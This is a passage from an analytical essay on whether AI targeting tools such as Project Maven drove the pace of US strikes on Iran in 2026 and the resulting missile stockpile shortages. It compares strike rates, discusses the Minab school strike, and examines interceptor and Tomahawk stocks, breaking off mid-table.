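He didn't explain how anyone had used Grok in combat. The declaration, as quoted in eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*, credits Maven with enabling the strikes and mentions Grok's contribution separately. CSIS and Manson both name Claude as the language model in Maven during the campaign. The declaration is decent evidence that American forces hit about 2,000 targets in four days with Maven's help, but it only weakly supports the claim that Grok contributed much.

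Together with the running totals that officials announced, the declaration shows how the pace of strikes changed.

| Time since the war began | Targets struck so far | Average per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Over 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| 4 days | 2,000 | About 330 |
| 31 days | 11,000 | About 330 |
| 38 days | Over 13,000 | About 290 |

The averages are approximate because the totals are round numbers from different officials, and Stanley may have counted only strikes that Maven supported. Still, the pace seems to have dropped sharply after the first day and then barely changed for five weeks. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says in an interview, *AI Targeting Systems Are Coming—But Not as Fast as You Think* (Klonick, Feldstein and Patja, 2026), that a target was struck every 70 seconds. That fits the first day, but the average for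 the campaign is one every four minutes.

A strike rate that holds steady for weeks suggests either a limit that resets each day, such as the number of flights or crew hours available, or a plan that called for about 300 strikes a day. Shrinking weapon stocks would normally make the rate fall. But the total could stay steady even as one type of missile runs short, because commanders can use a different one or send aircraft closer with ordinary bombs.

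### From 5,000 a day to 340

At 5,000 targets a day, Maven's users could have processed 190,000 in 38 days. American forces struck about 13,000, or 7% of that number. Maven's users could have processed those 13,000 in under three days.

Staff first nominate a target by proposing it with supporting intelligence. Someone with authority then approves it, planners assign a weapon and an aircraft or launcher, and a crew carries out the strike. The official's 5,000 a day belongs near the start of that sequence and the White House's 13,000 at the end. The Pentagon has not released counts of the targets nominated or approved in Iran, so outsiders can't tell at which stage most of them dropped out, or whether staff ever had 5,000 a day to consider.

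Weapons are one possible limit, but there are at least four others.

Air planners normally work 72 hours ahead. They choose targets, match weapons to them, divide up the available aircraft and then issue the day's orders. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that AI could shorten this cycle, but much of the necessary data is in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. Because planners start a new cycle every day and the cycles overlap, the long lead time does not by itself reduce the number of strikes. But it does make moving targets harder to hit, since a missile launcher found today may be somewhere else in three days. The number of aircraft, tankers and rested crews determines how many strikes are possible each day, however many targets are found.

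Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes to approve or reject each target. Reviewing 340 targets a day would take 57 hours of work, or five people on twelve-hour shifts. Reviewing 5,000 a day would take 833 hours, or about 70 people. An army can find 70 reviewers, but they would need the authority and training to reject targets. Manson found in 2023 and 2024 that software was replacing people at three of the six points where a human used to act in the decision process around Maven. At a fourth, the human was becoming a supervisor. The commander still made the final decision to strike.

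The White House's total of 13,000 targets included more than 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. Iran has a finite number of such worthwhile targets. Software can keep the list full by adding sites that Iran has repaired or that matter less, but each addition is worth less than the one before. Some of the most valuable targets are also hard to destroy permanently. American assessments reportedly found that Iran could still field up to 70% of its pre-war mobile missile launchers, according to *Missing Intelligence*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI.

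Political leaders decide how long a campaign lasts, which places are off limits and what the bombing is for. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, compares the Iran figures with the counts of sorties and bombs that American officials kept in Vietnam, which proved a poor measure of success. He judges that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the air strikes but did not bring strategic success.

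A shortage of weapons could explain the gap between 5,000 and 340, but so could any of these other limits, even if weapons were plentiful. The gap does make it unlikely that finding targets was what held American forces back. Showing that weapons were the limit would require figures for the weapons themselves.

### Israel and Ukraine

Israeli figures come closer to separating the targets found from those attacked. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that an AI system had produced 100 targets a day in Gaza during the eleven-day war of May 2021, compared with about 50 a year previously. By his account, forces attacked half of the new targets. The increase of about 700-fold is exaggerated because it compares quiet years with days of intense fighting, when far more intelligence arrives and far more people look at it. The share attacked is more informative, because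 it shows that even in a small territory close to Israeli air bases, half the targets were not attacked at first.

The figures for Israel's war that began in October 2023 are more contentious. In April 2024 the magazine *+972*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said that they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, and that they knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. At that rate, about 3,700 people could have been marked in error. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, which would mean the 37,000 names were not a target list. Outsiders have no records that could settle the dispute.

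Finding targets at this rate also required the physical capacity to store data. Feldstein says Israel was intercepting about a million phone calls a day from Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank and ran out of room on its own servers. Its signals intelligence unit then used Microsoft data centres in the Netherlands and Ireland until an investigation by *The Guardian* led Microsoft to withdraw.

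Ukraine's defence ministry said in 2024 that its Avengers software was recognising up to 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week in video from drones and cameras. That is about 1,700 a day, well above the American strike rate in Iran, but the same tank may be counted many times, and some of the vehicles will already be wrecks.

A better measure for Ukraine may be the delay between finding a target and hitting it. Manson describes a case in which the United States, using Maven, told Ukraine where it believed a Russian mobile missile launcher was, and Ukrainian forces hit it 18 minutes later. That is quick enough to catch a launcher before it moves, which a 72-hour plan could not do. But this is a single success that people involved chose to describe, so it shows that such speed is possible, but not that it is usual.

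### Accuracy and the Minab school

Speed is worth little if the targets are wrong, and Maven's accuracy has varied widely with the setting. Feldstein says models that succeeded 70% of the time in dusty places such as Afghanistan succeeded less than 30% of the time in the forests of the Philippines. Early versions also struggled with the distinctions that the law of war requires. The aim was to tell men, women and children apart, but according to Manson, Microsoft at one stage found finer categories too difficult and settled for two, people and vehicles. The models have improved since, but the Pentagon has not published error rates for Iran.

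The worst known error of the campaign was the American strike on a school in Minab, and it did not come from a model misreading an image. The school had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Between 2013 and 2016, according to the law and security forum Just Security, it gained its own fence, three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly drew up the strike coordinates from that listing without checking it against recent imagery.

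An American analyst had noticed the changes in 2019. The warning never reached the people choosing targets because the systems involved did not communicate, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the *Los Angeles Times*. Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the agency, which concentrated on missiles, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

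Accounts differ on Maven's part in the strike on an Iranian school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people and not the software, as officials did in March. Investigators' findings that reached the American press in September put more weight on the software. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) carries Chinese state television's summary of those findings, which listed poor intelligence, old images and excessive reliance on AI as causes. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on potential targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it.

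These accounts can be reconciled. People made the original error and failed to correct it, and some of them checked less carefully because they assumed the software was checking. Much of what is known is still second-hand, though. Central Command received the findings of an independent investigation in April, according to Egypt Independent, but members of Congress were still demanding their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By late September the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility.

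Faster processing makes this kind of mistake harder to catch. Suppose 1% of the entries on a target list are wrong and a team of 20 people checks the list on twelve-hour shifts. At 100 targets a day, there is one wrong entry and the team has 144 minutes of staff time per target. At 5,000 a day, there are 50 wrong entries and the team has less than three minutes per target. Ranking the list better would not help, because a school listed in the database as a naval base would be ranked as a naval base.

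Software could also have prevented the strike. Maven is best at combining scattered records, and it could have shown an officer the analyst's note if someone had first connected it to the system that held the note.

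## Which weapons ran short, and which did not?

Seven kinds of American missile account for most of the shortage. Four are interceptors. Patriot and THAAD launch from the ground, and SM-3 and SM-6 launch from ships. THAAD reaches higher and farther than Patriot. The other three are stand-off weapons for hitting targets on land. Ships and submarines fire the Tomahawk, aircraft carry the JASSM, and Army rocket launchers fire the PrSM, a new missile first used in combat in this war.

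| Weapon | Stock before the war | Used | Left | Back to pre-war stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | 2,330 | Over 1,500 (two-thirds) | 759–827 | Mid-2029 or later |
| THAAD | 452 | 174–218 by late July (half by November) | 234–278 in late July | End of 2029 |
| SM-3 | 410 | 130–250 | 160–280 | Early 2029 |
| SM-6 | No count | About a third | About two-thirds | Early 2029 |
| Tomahawk | About 3,000 | Over 1,000 (a third) | About 2,000 | Late 2030 |
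| JASSM | 4,400 | Over 1,100 (up to a third) | 2,900–3,300 | By mid-2027 |
| PrSM | 90 | 40–70 | 20–50 | By mid-2027 |

Nearly all of these figures are CSIS estimates reported by other outlets. The April figures for JASSM and PrSM come from Small Wars Journal (2026), and those for SM-3 come from its *Part 3* (2026). The July counts for Patriot and THAAD come from Stars and Stripes (2026), and the Tomahawk figures come from CFR. The remaining stocks of SM-3, JASSM and PrSM are calculated by subtraction. The SM-6 figure comes from CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*, which gives one share for the whole Standard Missile family. CSIS published its latest count on 10 November 2026, and the shares in brackets come from the summary in J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026).

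Chris Park of CSIS worked out the recovery dates in May. American forces fired more missiles when fighting resumed in July, so the interceptor dates are probably too early by now. His dates also assume that Congress pays for the very large orders in the 2027 budget. In *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, he expected the Patriots from those orders to start arriving in May 2029 and the Tomahawks in March 2030.

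JASSM and PrSM stocks recover fastest. The Air Force had bought nearly 500 JASSMs a year for a decade, so many were already on order. The Army had hardly any PrSMs to begin with, so it had few to replace, and it had ordered 964 between 2024 and 2026.

### Counting a classified stockpile

The Pentagon does not publish its missile stocks, so outsiders reconstruct them. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* explains the method.

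1. Add up the missiles delivered to the US military, using annual budget documents, and leave out any older than about 20 years.
2. Take off 5% for training and testing.
3. Subtract the missiles that American forces fired in earlier campaigns and those that went to Ukraine from American stores.
4. Estimate use in Iran from Pentagon statements, data from the Gulf states, the forces present and past habits of use.

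The fourth step is the weakest, which is why CSIS gives ranges. For Tomahawk and JASSM, it relied on totals that officials had given to newspapers, which go out of date quickly. The *Washington Post* reported more than 850 Tomahawks in the first month, and the *Wall Street Journal* later reported more than 1,000. Ruhe and Cicurel (2026), in *Arsenal of Procrastination*, a July study for the Washington think tank JINSA, still used 850.

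Estimates also differ because they count different versions of a missile. Ruhe and Cicurel of JINSA say that American forces used 42% of their JASSMs, while CSIS's figures imply 25% to 33%. Both start from about 1,100 fired, but JINSA counts only the extended-range version. CSIS leaves as many as 400 older Patriots out of its total.

Rules of thumb do worse than either. Ruhe and Cicurel multiply the 7,780 missiles and drones that Iran fired by the standard two interceptors for each, which gives 15,560 for all the defending countries. But most of them were probably drones, which American forces usually shot down with something cheaper. For missiles alone, two may be too low. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, estimated that American and allied forces used about 1,738 surface-to-air weapons against 565 ballistic and 57 cruise missiles in the first four days, according to Defense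 One's *US has too few interceptors to deter war with China, experts say*, which works out to 2.8 for each missile.

The widest disagreement is over THAAD.

| Estimate for THAAD | Stock before the war | Used | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, April | 360 | 190–290 | 53–81% |
| Ruhe and Cicurel, July | 384 | 200 | 52% |
| CSIS, July | 452 | 174–218 | 38–48% |
| CNN's sources, August | Not given | Not given | Nearly 80% |
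| CSIS, November | Not given | Not given | About half |

*Media Monitor* (2026) gives the April figures in its summary of an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies. Most of the change between CSIS's two estimates comes from the starting stock, which grew by 92 missiles. In April CSIS believed the United States had received no new THAAD interceptors since August 2023, but by May Park had newer schedules that showed deliveries already under way, which may explain the increase.

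Payne Institute's *US Burned Through Up to 80% of THAAD Missiles in Iran War* (2026) had already given 80% as a maximum in June. That matches the top of CSIS's April range, so it may just repeat CSIS's worst case. CNN's report is harder to dismiss because its sources knew about a recent inventory assessment, but they were anonymous, and CNN did not say how many missiles the US started with.

The United States has eight THAAD batteries, and each holds 48 interceptors. The interceptors in CSIS's July count would fill about five of the batteries once. If 80% of 452 interceptors are gone, the 90 left would not fill two. CSIS's estimate of about half is better documented, but nobody outside the government can rule out the 80% figure.

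In August, CBS News' *U.S. has used nearly all its stockpile of long-range missiles* cited unnamed sources. Its headline fits the Army's missiles but not the Navy's or the Air Force's. CFR wrote that month that the Army's PrSM and its predecessor, ATACMS, were almost gone, but about two-thirds of the Tomahawks remained.

In September, the Pentagon's inspector general confirmed "strategic inventory shortfalls", according to CBS News' *Pentagon inspector general says $22.3B spent on Iran war munitions*. President Trump had insisted that stocks were full. The inspector general also reported that the war had cost $33.4 billion by 30 June, including $22.3 billion for munitions, according to Al-Monitor's *US military confirms Iran war has led to munitions shortfall* (2026).

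### Short for which war?

CSIS said in April and again in November that the United States had enough missiles to keep fighting Iran. When it calls weapons "short", it means there are too few for a war with China. Ruhe and Cicurel quote an American official who was less confident about Iran, telling the *Washington Post* in July that there were not enough munitions "to safely sustain operations" in a wider war.

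JINSA's target for each stockpile is 3.5 times what American forces used in the 39-day campaign. That allows twice the campaign's use for China, an amount equal to it for a regional war, and half of it for reserve. The targets come to 4,200 Patriots, 700 THAADs and 2,975 Tomahawks. By that standard, the prewar stock of about 3,100 Tomahawks was just large enough, while the Patriot stock was barely half of what it should have been. The multipliers are a rough planning assumption, with the odd result that the estimated need for China would have been lower if American forces had fired fewer missiles at Iran.

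### What stayed plentiful

CFR lists mortar rounds, artillery shells and gravity bombs among the weapons that the war did not deplete. Gravity bombs matter most here because many of the strikes used them. A JDAM guidance kit makes an ordinary bomb precise, and the kit and bomb together cost less than $100,000. A JASSM carries the same 1,000 pounds just as accurately for $2.6 million, the price of at least 26 guided bombs. Smaller glide bombs, the JAGM (the Hellfire's successor), and the Sidewinder and AMRAAM air-to-air missiles are also in good supply, although an AMRAAM costs about $1 million.

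Guided bombs are plentiful now partly because of an earlier shortage. JDAM kits ran low during the campaign against Islamic State, and the Pentagon began buying more of them in 2016.

Artillery shells are the doubtful item on CFR's list. An analyst quoted in April in TRT World's *US running low on military stockpiles* called 155 mm shells, the standard Western artillery calibre, the clearest case of a serious American stockpile problem. The two views conflict less than they seem to. An air campaign against Iran uses almost no artillery, so it could not have depleted the shells, but the United States had already given Ukraine a great many of them.

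Some weapons are in short supply even though hardly any were used in the war. CSIS includes long-range anti-ship missiles in this group because existing stocks would shrink rapidly in a war with a strong navy.

### Switching to cheaper weapons

Once American forces had wrecked much of Iran's air defences, pilots could fly closer and drop bombs. The switch away from stand-off missiles began on the fifth day, and by the fourteenth day, long-range weapons made up less than 1% of the munitions used, according to NEWSru.co.il's *CSIS* (2026), a summary of the November update. This helps explain why the strike rate held steady while stocks of the best missiles shrank.

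The 1% figure may not hold for the whole campaign. Between the end of the first month and the ceasefire, the reported totals rose by about 150 Tomahawks and 100 JASSMs, while American forces struck roughly 2,000 more targets. Late reporting could explain some of the increase, but CSIS also notes that B-52 bombers flying from British bases kept firing JASSMs, apparently at targets too distant or too well defended for other weapons.

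Against drones, American and Gulf forces used aircraft and helicopters with guns, small guided rockets, purpose-built interceptor drones and air-to-air missiles. They did not have enough of the cheap options, so they sometimes fired a million-dollar AMRAAM at a drone that may have cost $50,000. The United States also fielded a $35,000 copy of Iran's Shahed attack drone, with a range of roughly 500 miles and a warhead of only 40 pounds. It had too few to match Iran's salvos.

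Defenders had few alternatives for stopping ballistic missiles. Only Patriot, THAAD and Standard Missile interceptors can do it, and the ships carrying Standard Missiles were generally too far away, as Park explained in July in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*. After the first week, cheap weapons could readily replace expensive ones for bombing Iran, but they could almost never do so for stopping its missiles (economists would say the elasticity of substitution was close to zero). Defenders who run low can only fire fewer interceptors at each missile or leave some places less protected. The pressure eased because Iran's ballistic missile launches fell by 90% within a week.

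The same substitution might fail against China, whose air defences are far denser. The United States has many accurate weapons with ranges under 300 miles, but aircraft could not safely get that close until they had worn those defences down.

### Taking from other regions and from allies

A force can run short of a weapon in one region while it still has stocks elsewhere. The 1,000 Tomahawks may have been nearly all those available in the Middle East, even though 2,000 remained worldwide. A destroyer or cruiser typically carries between 10 and 61 of them and has to return to port to reload.

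The Pentagon filled such gaps by moving weapons. It may have taken THAAD components from South Korea in March. It sent most of its extended-range JASSMs from the United States and the Pacific to the Middle East, leaving only about 425 elsewhere, Ruhe and Cicurel estimate. In a 2024 war game about China, organised by a congressional committee with CSIS, the American side used 500 in three weeks.

Allies have also had to wait.

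- Japan's order for 400 Tomahawks may arrive late, although one of its destroyers already has the equipment to fire them.
- The Pentagon has warned Lithuania and other Baltic and Scandinavian buyers that their Patriots could be delayed. Switzerland has threatened to buy a different system.
- Taiwan has a backlog of almost $30 billion in American arms, including Patriots, according to Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap*.
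- Saudi Arabia ordered 360 THAAD interceptors in 2017 and has received only some of them.

These delays affect the American recovery dates. Park found that THAAD deliveries to the United States had apparently moved ahead of those to allies. The American stock refills sooner because the Saudi and Emirati stocks, which those countries also drew down heavily against Iran, refill later. The American date therefore understates how long the shortage will last for everyone who depends on the same factory.

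### Ukraine ran short of shells

Ukraine ran short of ordinary artillery shells in 2023 and 2024. In March 2023 its defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, wrote to his European Union counterparts that Ukraine was firing about 110,000 155 mm shells a month, a quarter as many as Russia, and that its guns could have fired 594,000. Ukraine was therefore firing less than a fifth of what its guns could manage, which is good evidence that shells, rather than guns, limited its fire.

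The gap in ammunition persisted through the following winter. In January 2024 Reznikov's successor, Rustem Umerov, told the same ministers that Ukraine could fire no more than 2,000 shells a day, less than a third of the Russian rate. In April, General Christopher Cavoli, the American commander in Europe, told Congress that Russia was firing five shells for every Ukrainian one and that the ratio could reach ten to one within weeks. Reznikov, Umerov and Cavoli were all asking for more ammunition, and their counts may not cover the same calibres, so the exact ratios deserve some caution, but all three described Ukraine as far behind.

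Drones already gave Ukrainian gunners a constant view of the front, so crews almost certainly left alone many Russian positions they could see. The ministers' letters don't show how many, because they count shells, not targets. If crews spent their few rounds on the most dangerous targets, the loss was smaller than the ratio of shells suggests.

Drones then became a partial substitute for shells. Small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into the target by video, can both find and strike targets. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI reported in February 2025 that tactical drones accounted for 60–70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. They also found that 60–80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones never reached their target, so each hit on a target took 2.5 to 5 launches on average. Ukraine could afford this because each drone cost only a few hundred dollars. Russia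 also built up its own drone force, which limited how much the change favoured Ukraine.

By 2026 the weapon Ukraine most lacked was the Patriot interceptor, and a drone with a range of about 20 miles could not replace it against ballistic missiles. Ukraine had received about 600 interceptors since the start of the war. President Zelensky wrote to Trump about the pain of seeing "Patriot batteries with no missiles loaded" after a weekend in which Russia fired 54 cruise, 30 ballistic and three hypersonic missiles. CSIS reported in July that Ukraine had few interceptors left and was seeking 300 before winter. The factory makes about 650 a year and sends roughly half to foreign buyers, so Ukraine's request would take up nearly all of a year's exports.

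The United States has listed 102 kinds of equipment as aid to Ukraine, and CSIS counts only four that American forces also used in the air war against Iran. The Patriot is the most important of the four. Zelensky met its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, on 28 July to discuss building a version in Ukraine, but Defense One reports that such a deal would produce no usable missiles until 2030.

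## Did faster targeting cause the shortages?

Targeting can affect a stockpile only through an identity, an equation that is true by definition:

weapons used = targets attacked × weapons per target

Better perception can help a force find and attack more targets. It can also show exactly where each target is, so the force needs fewer weapons to destroy it. A force that attacks 100 targets a day with three weapons each uses 300 weapons. If AI lets it attack 1,000 targets a day with one weapon each, its daily use more than triples, to 1,000 weapons.

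If the number of targets had only tripled, use would have stayed at 300. Finding a target also uses nothing from the stockpile until someone attacks it. Maven's users could reportedly process 5,000 targets a day, but American forces struck only about 340 a day in Iran.

### Fewer weapons for each target

Air forces were cutting the number of weapons per target long before AI. Hallion's *Precision Guided Munitions and the New Era of Warfare* gives the number of unguided 2,000-pound bombs needed for a 90% chance of hitting a 60-by-100-foot target. Hallion measures accuracy by the distance from the aim point within which half the bombs land.

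| War | Half of bombs land within | Bombs needed | Aircraft needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 3,300 feet | 9,070 | 3,024 |
| Korea | 1,000 feet | 1,100 | 550 |
| Vietnam | 400 feet | 176 | 44 |

The number of bombs needed to hit a target falls faster than the miss distance because bombs scatter over an area. Between Korea and Vietnam, the miss distance fell to 40% of its earlier value, so the area and the number of bombs needed both fell to 16%.

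The wartime figure may well be too high. Air Force Magazine (2010) puts the average miss at 1,200 feet in 1943 and about 1,000 feet by the end of the war. At that accuracy, the same calculation gives roughly 1,100 to 1,600 bombs instead of 9,070.

Guided bombs cut the number of bombs needed to hit a target to single figures. Hallion compares two attacks on a power plant measuring 400 by 500 feet. By his account, 108 B-17 bombers had to drop 648 bombs for a 96% chance of two hits in the Second World War, while one aircraft could do the same with two laser-guided bombs in the 1991 Gulf War. The Gulf War figure is too optimistic, because GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that bombs from the F-117 stealth aircraft hit 41–60% of the time in 1991, not the 80% that the Pentagon and the manufacturer had reported. At those rates, two hits would take three to five bombs on average, still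 less than 1% of 648.

According to Mehuron's *Evolution of Precision Strike*, destroying one span of a bridge took 240 tons of bombs in 1944 and 200 tons in 1965. By 1972 it took 12.5 tons, because the same type of fighter, the F-4D, now carried laser-guided bombs. In 1991 it took four tons.

By 2026, American air strikes used so few weapons per target that better perception could do little to reduce the number. According to the sworn Pentagon declaration about the first four days in Iran, American forces used 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets, or about one each. The numbers are round, and a large compound can count as one target or several, but a force can't go much below one weapon per target. Better perception can still save a weapon by keeping planners from hitting a decoy or a launcher that has already left. Otherwise, in a campaign like this, it mainly affects munitions use by changing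 how many targets the force attacks.

Small drones have more room to improve. In Ukraine, first-person-view drones needed 2.5 to 5 launches per hit, partly because jamming cuts the radio link between drone and pilot. AI terminal guidance locks on to the target and steers the drone through the last part of its flight, so losing the link matters less. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) cites a Russian claim that the Lancet, an attack drone that uses smuggled Nvidia modules for autonomous targeting, hit its target 77.7% of the time by mid-2024, which would be about 1.3 launches per hit. If ordinary drones could match that rate, Ukraine would need about half to three quarters fewer launches per hit.

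The Lancet figure is a claim by the side that makes the drone, and it is unclear how much of the Lancet's success comes from the software. A Lancet also costs $30,000 to $35,000, while a first-person-view drone costs a few hundred dollars. Ukraine's Bumblebee is a closer comparison. It had flown more than 1,000 combat missions with AI terminal guidance by spring 2025, but Ruzic gives no hit rate for it. Steckler notes that the best object-detection models small enough to run on a drone perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions.

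### The rebound effect

If each target takes fewer weapons, commanders may strike more targets, so total weapons use may not fall. Economists call this the rebound effect. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons described an extreme case, in which more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

In the opening example, cutting weapons per target from three to one should save 200 of the 300 weapons used each day. The size of the rebound depends on how many targets the force then attacks.

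| Targets attacked | Weapons per target | Weapons used | Share of the expected saving lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (before) | 3 | 300 | – |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0% |
| 180 | 1 | 180 | 40% |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 450% |

Rebound above 100% means the improvement has increased total use. Some of the increase in the last row may not be rebound. A force may attack more targets because each one now costs less to attack, or because software found more of them. Records of total use can't separate these two causes.

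Evidence of rebound in war is suggestive but messy. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm Air War* reports that in 1991 the United States dropped 85% as many tons of bombs a day as it had averaged against Germany and Japan. This is weak evidence of rebound, because only about 10% of the bombs dropped in 1991 were guided. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a better example. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons*, written days before it began, reports that the Pentagon planned to strike ten times as many targets on the first day as in 1991, with fewer than half the aircraft. Planners had used the gain in accuracy to lengthen the target list 14 years before Project Maven began.

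Conetta (2017), looking beyond single campaigns, estimates that destroying a target now takes about 2% as many weapons as in the Vietnam era, so the United States would have to attack fifty times as many targets to use the same number. He thinks accuracy has made governments more willing to start wars, because war looks cheaper and safer, and more willing to attack places where commanders would once have feared killing too many civilians. He counts American air campaigns in a dozen countries since the end of the Cold War. American aircraft dropped more than 70,000 bombs in Afghanistan and more than 150,000 in Iraq and Syria between 2001 and 2020.

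Those totals don't show what would have happened without guided bombs. The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the absence of a rival superpower are also good explanations for many of these campaigns. Conetta's mechanism is plausible, but a count of bombs can't show how large its effect was.

More accurate weapons also made finding targets more valuable. In *Beast in the Machine*, Dougherty (2026) expects combat to become a contest to find the enemy once weapons rarely miss. Guided bombs made targets easy to hit and left finding them as the slower step, which AI then sped up.

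### Interceptors follow the attacker's launches

When the weapon is an interceptor, the "target" in the identity is an incoming missile or drone, so the attacker largely decides how many targets there are. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones in the first four days, according to CSIS. American and Gulf batteries launched 943 Patriots in the same period, according to *Over 5,000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (2026) from FPRI, a Philadelphia think tank. Gulf crews fired nearly twice as many of these as American crews. The speed of American strike planning does not explain why Gulf batteries fired at incoming missiles.

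In earlier fighting, too, the number of interceptors used depended on what the other side launched and how many interceptors the defenders chose to fire at each missile. American forces fired about 150 THAAD interceptors and 80 SM-3s during the twelve-day war of June 2025, and American ships fired hundreds of Standard Missiles during the campaign against the Houthis in Yemen.

That choice can matter as much as the size of the attack. In a hypothetical attack, 500 missiles arrive and each interceptor independently has an 80% chance of a hit.

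| Firing policy | Interceptors used | Missiles that get through |
|---|---|---|
| One at each missile | 500 | 100 |
| Two at once | 1,000 | 20 |
| Three at once | 1,500 | 4 |
| One, then a second only if the first misses | 600 | 20 |

Firing a second interceptor only if the first misses stops as many missiles as firing two at once and uses 40% fewer interceptors. This works only if the crew can see whether the first shot hit and still has time for a second. AI that told the crew sooner whether the first shot hit could therefore save some interceptors.

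Perception got worse in the Gulf, where Iran damaged or destroyed an early-warning radar in Qatar and several of the radars that guide THAAD. FPRI warns that defenders who track missiles less well must fire more interceptors at each one. RUSI's *Over 11,000 munitions in 16 Days of the Iran War*, which draws on the same Payne Institute database as FPRI, mentions 10 or 11 interceptors used on one missile and eight Patriots on one drone, but doesn't report how often this happened. CSIS says that American forces rarely fired Patriots at cheap drones, although Gulf forces may have done so early in the war.

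American strikes could still affect interceptor use indirectly. Destroying launchers reduces the number of missiles that defenders have to stop. Iran's ballistic missile launches fell by 90% within a week, and faster targeting may be part of the reason. But Iran reportedly kept up to 70% of its mobile launchers, so it may also have been saving missiles. More attacks may also provoke more retaliation. According to CFR, Trump reportedly called off a major attack in July for lack of interceptors, which makes sense only if he expected Iran to fire back. Faster targeting may therefore have increased or reduced interceptor use, and there is no good estimate of the net effect.

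### Most targets did not get a scarce missile

Faster targeting could more directly have used up the Tomahawk and the JASSM, which American forces fire at targets they have chosen. They fired about 2,100 of these missiles and struck more than 13,000 targets in all. If each missile went to a different target, the two types hit about one target in six. If planners sent two missiles to each target, they hit about one in twelve. American forces also fired fewer than 100 PrSMs, the other scarce strike missile.

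A high estimate of AI's share of missile use assumes that half of the 13,000 targets would not have been attacked without it, and that those targets received half of the missiles. AI would then account for about 500 Tomahawks and 550 JASSMs. Without it, the Navy would have about 2,500 Tomahawks left instead of 2,000.

The real effect was probably smaller, because the extra targets probably needed long-range missiles less often than the typical target did. Planners needed these missiles mainly for well-defended or distant sites such as air defences and command centres. Many of these sites are large and fixed, and the United States had watched Iran for decades, so analysts would have listed many of them without Maven. AI helps more with finding vehicles that have just moved and less important sites. By the time planners get to these, aircraft can often reach them with bombs that are still plentiful.

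American forces fired similar numbers of Tomahawk and JASSM missiles in the same campaign, presumably with the same targeting tools, yet one will take years longer to replace than the other. Park gives the average number the Pentagon ordered each year over the past decade.

| Missile | Average yearly orders | Used against Iran | Years of orders used | Back to pre-war stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
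| Tomahawk | 86 | Over 1,000 | About 12 | Late 2030 |
| Patriot | 225 | Over 1,500 | About 7 | Mid-2029 or later |
| JASSM | Nearly 500 | Over 1,100 | About 2 | By mid-2027 |

The campaign used up twelve years of Tomahawk orders and two years of JASSM orders. Past orders can explain that difference in a way targeting software can't. Three missiles are a small sample, and the Patriot's recovery date also depends on how many the factory sends abroad. Still, the three rank the same by years of past orders used up as they do by recovery date.

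### Shortages without AI

CSIS gives six reasons for the shortage, and AI is not one of them.

1. The war against Iran used between a third and a half of the stock of each key missile.
2. After the Cold War, the Pentagon planned for two short regional wars, against Iraq and North Korea, which would need far fewer munitions than a war with the Soviet Union.
3. At the Pentagon's urging, defence companies merged and organised themselves for efficient peacetime production. The number of main aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 to 5, and little spare capacity remained.
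4. Munitions compete badly for money inside the Pentagon. A ship or aircraft serves for 30 years and its presence may deter an enemy, while a missile sits in a bunker.
5. Other recent campaigns used up missiles. American forces fired at least 135 Tomahawks at the Houthis, 24 at Iran in June 2025 and 16 at Islamic State sites in Nigeria that December. They also used several dozen JASSMs in the Venezuela raid of January 2026.
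6. Transfers to Ukraine reduced American stocks, but mattered much only for the Patriot.

AI's absence from this list is only weak evidence that it didn't cause the shortages, since AI could have contributed to the first reason by raising the number of strikes. But the war explains only how fast the stock fell, not its initial size, which depended on strategy, industry and budgets.

By Ruhe and Cicurel's standard, the Patriot stock was already about 2,000 missiles short before the war, and the war used over 1,500 more. The Tomahawk stock was just large enough before the war, so its entire shortage is new. This rough comparison suggests that AI could have contributed most to the Tomahawk shortage and little to the Patriot shortage.

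Other reviews also trace the shortages to before 2026. According to Small Wars Journal, the think tanks CSIS and the American Enterprise Institute agree that five years of fighting in the Middle East had drawn down stocks before the Iran campaign began. In November 2026, GAO reported "persistent munitions shortages" and found that the Pentagon had no overarching plan linking production and funding to its total needs (John, 2026, *The Iran war drained U.S. missile stocks needed to deter China*). Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official now at CFR, told John that the roots of the shortage "date back decades".

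American forces had in fact run short in many earlier wars, as Loidolt (2025), in *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, recounts.

| War | What came under strain | What the Pentagon did |
|---|---|---|
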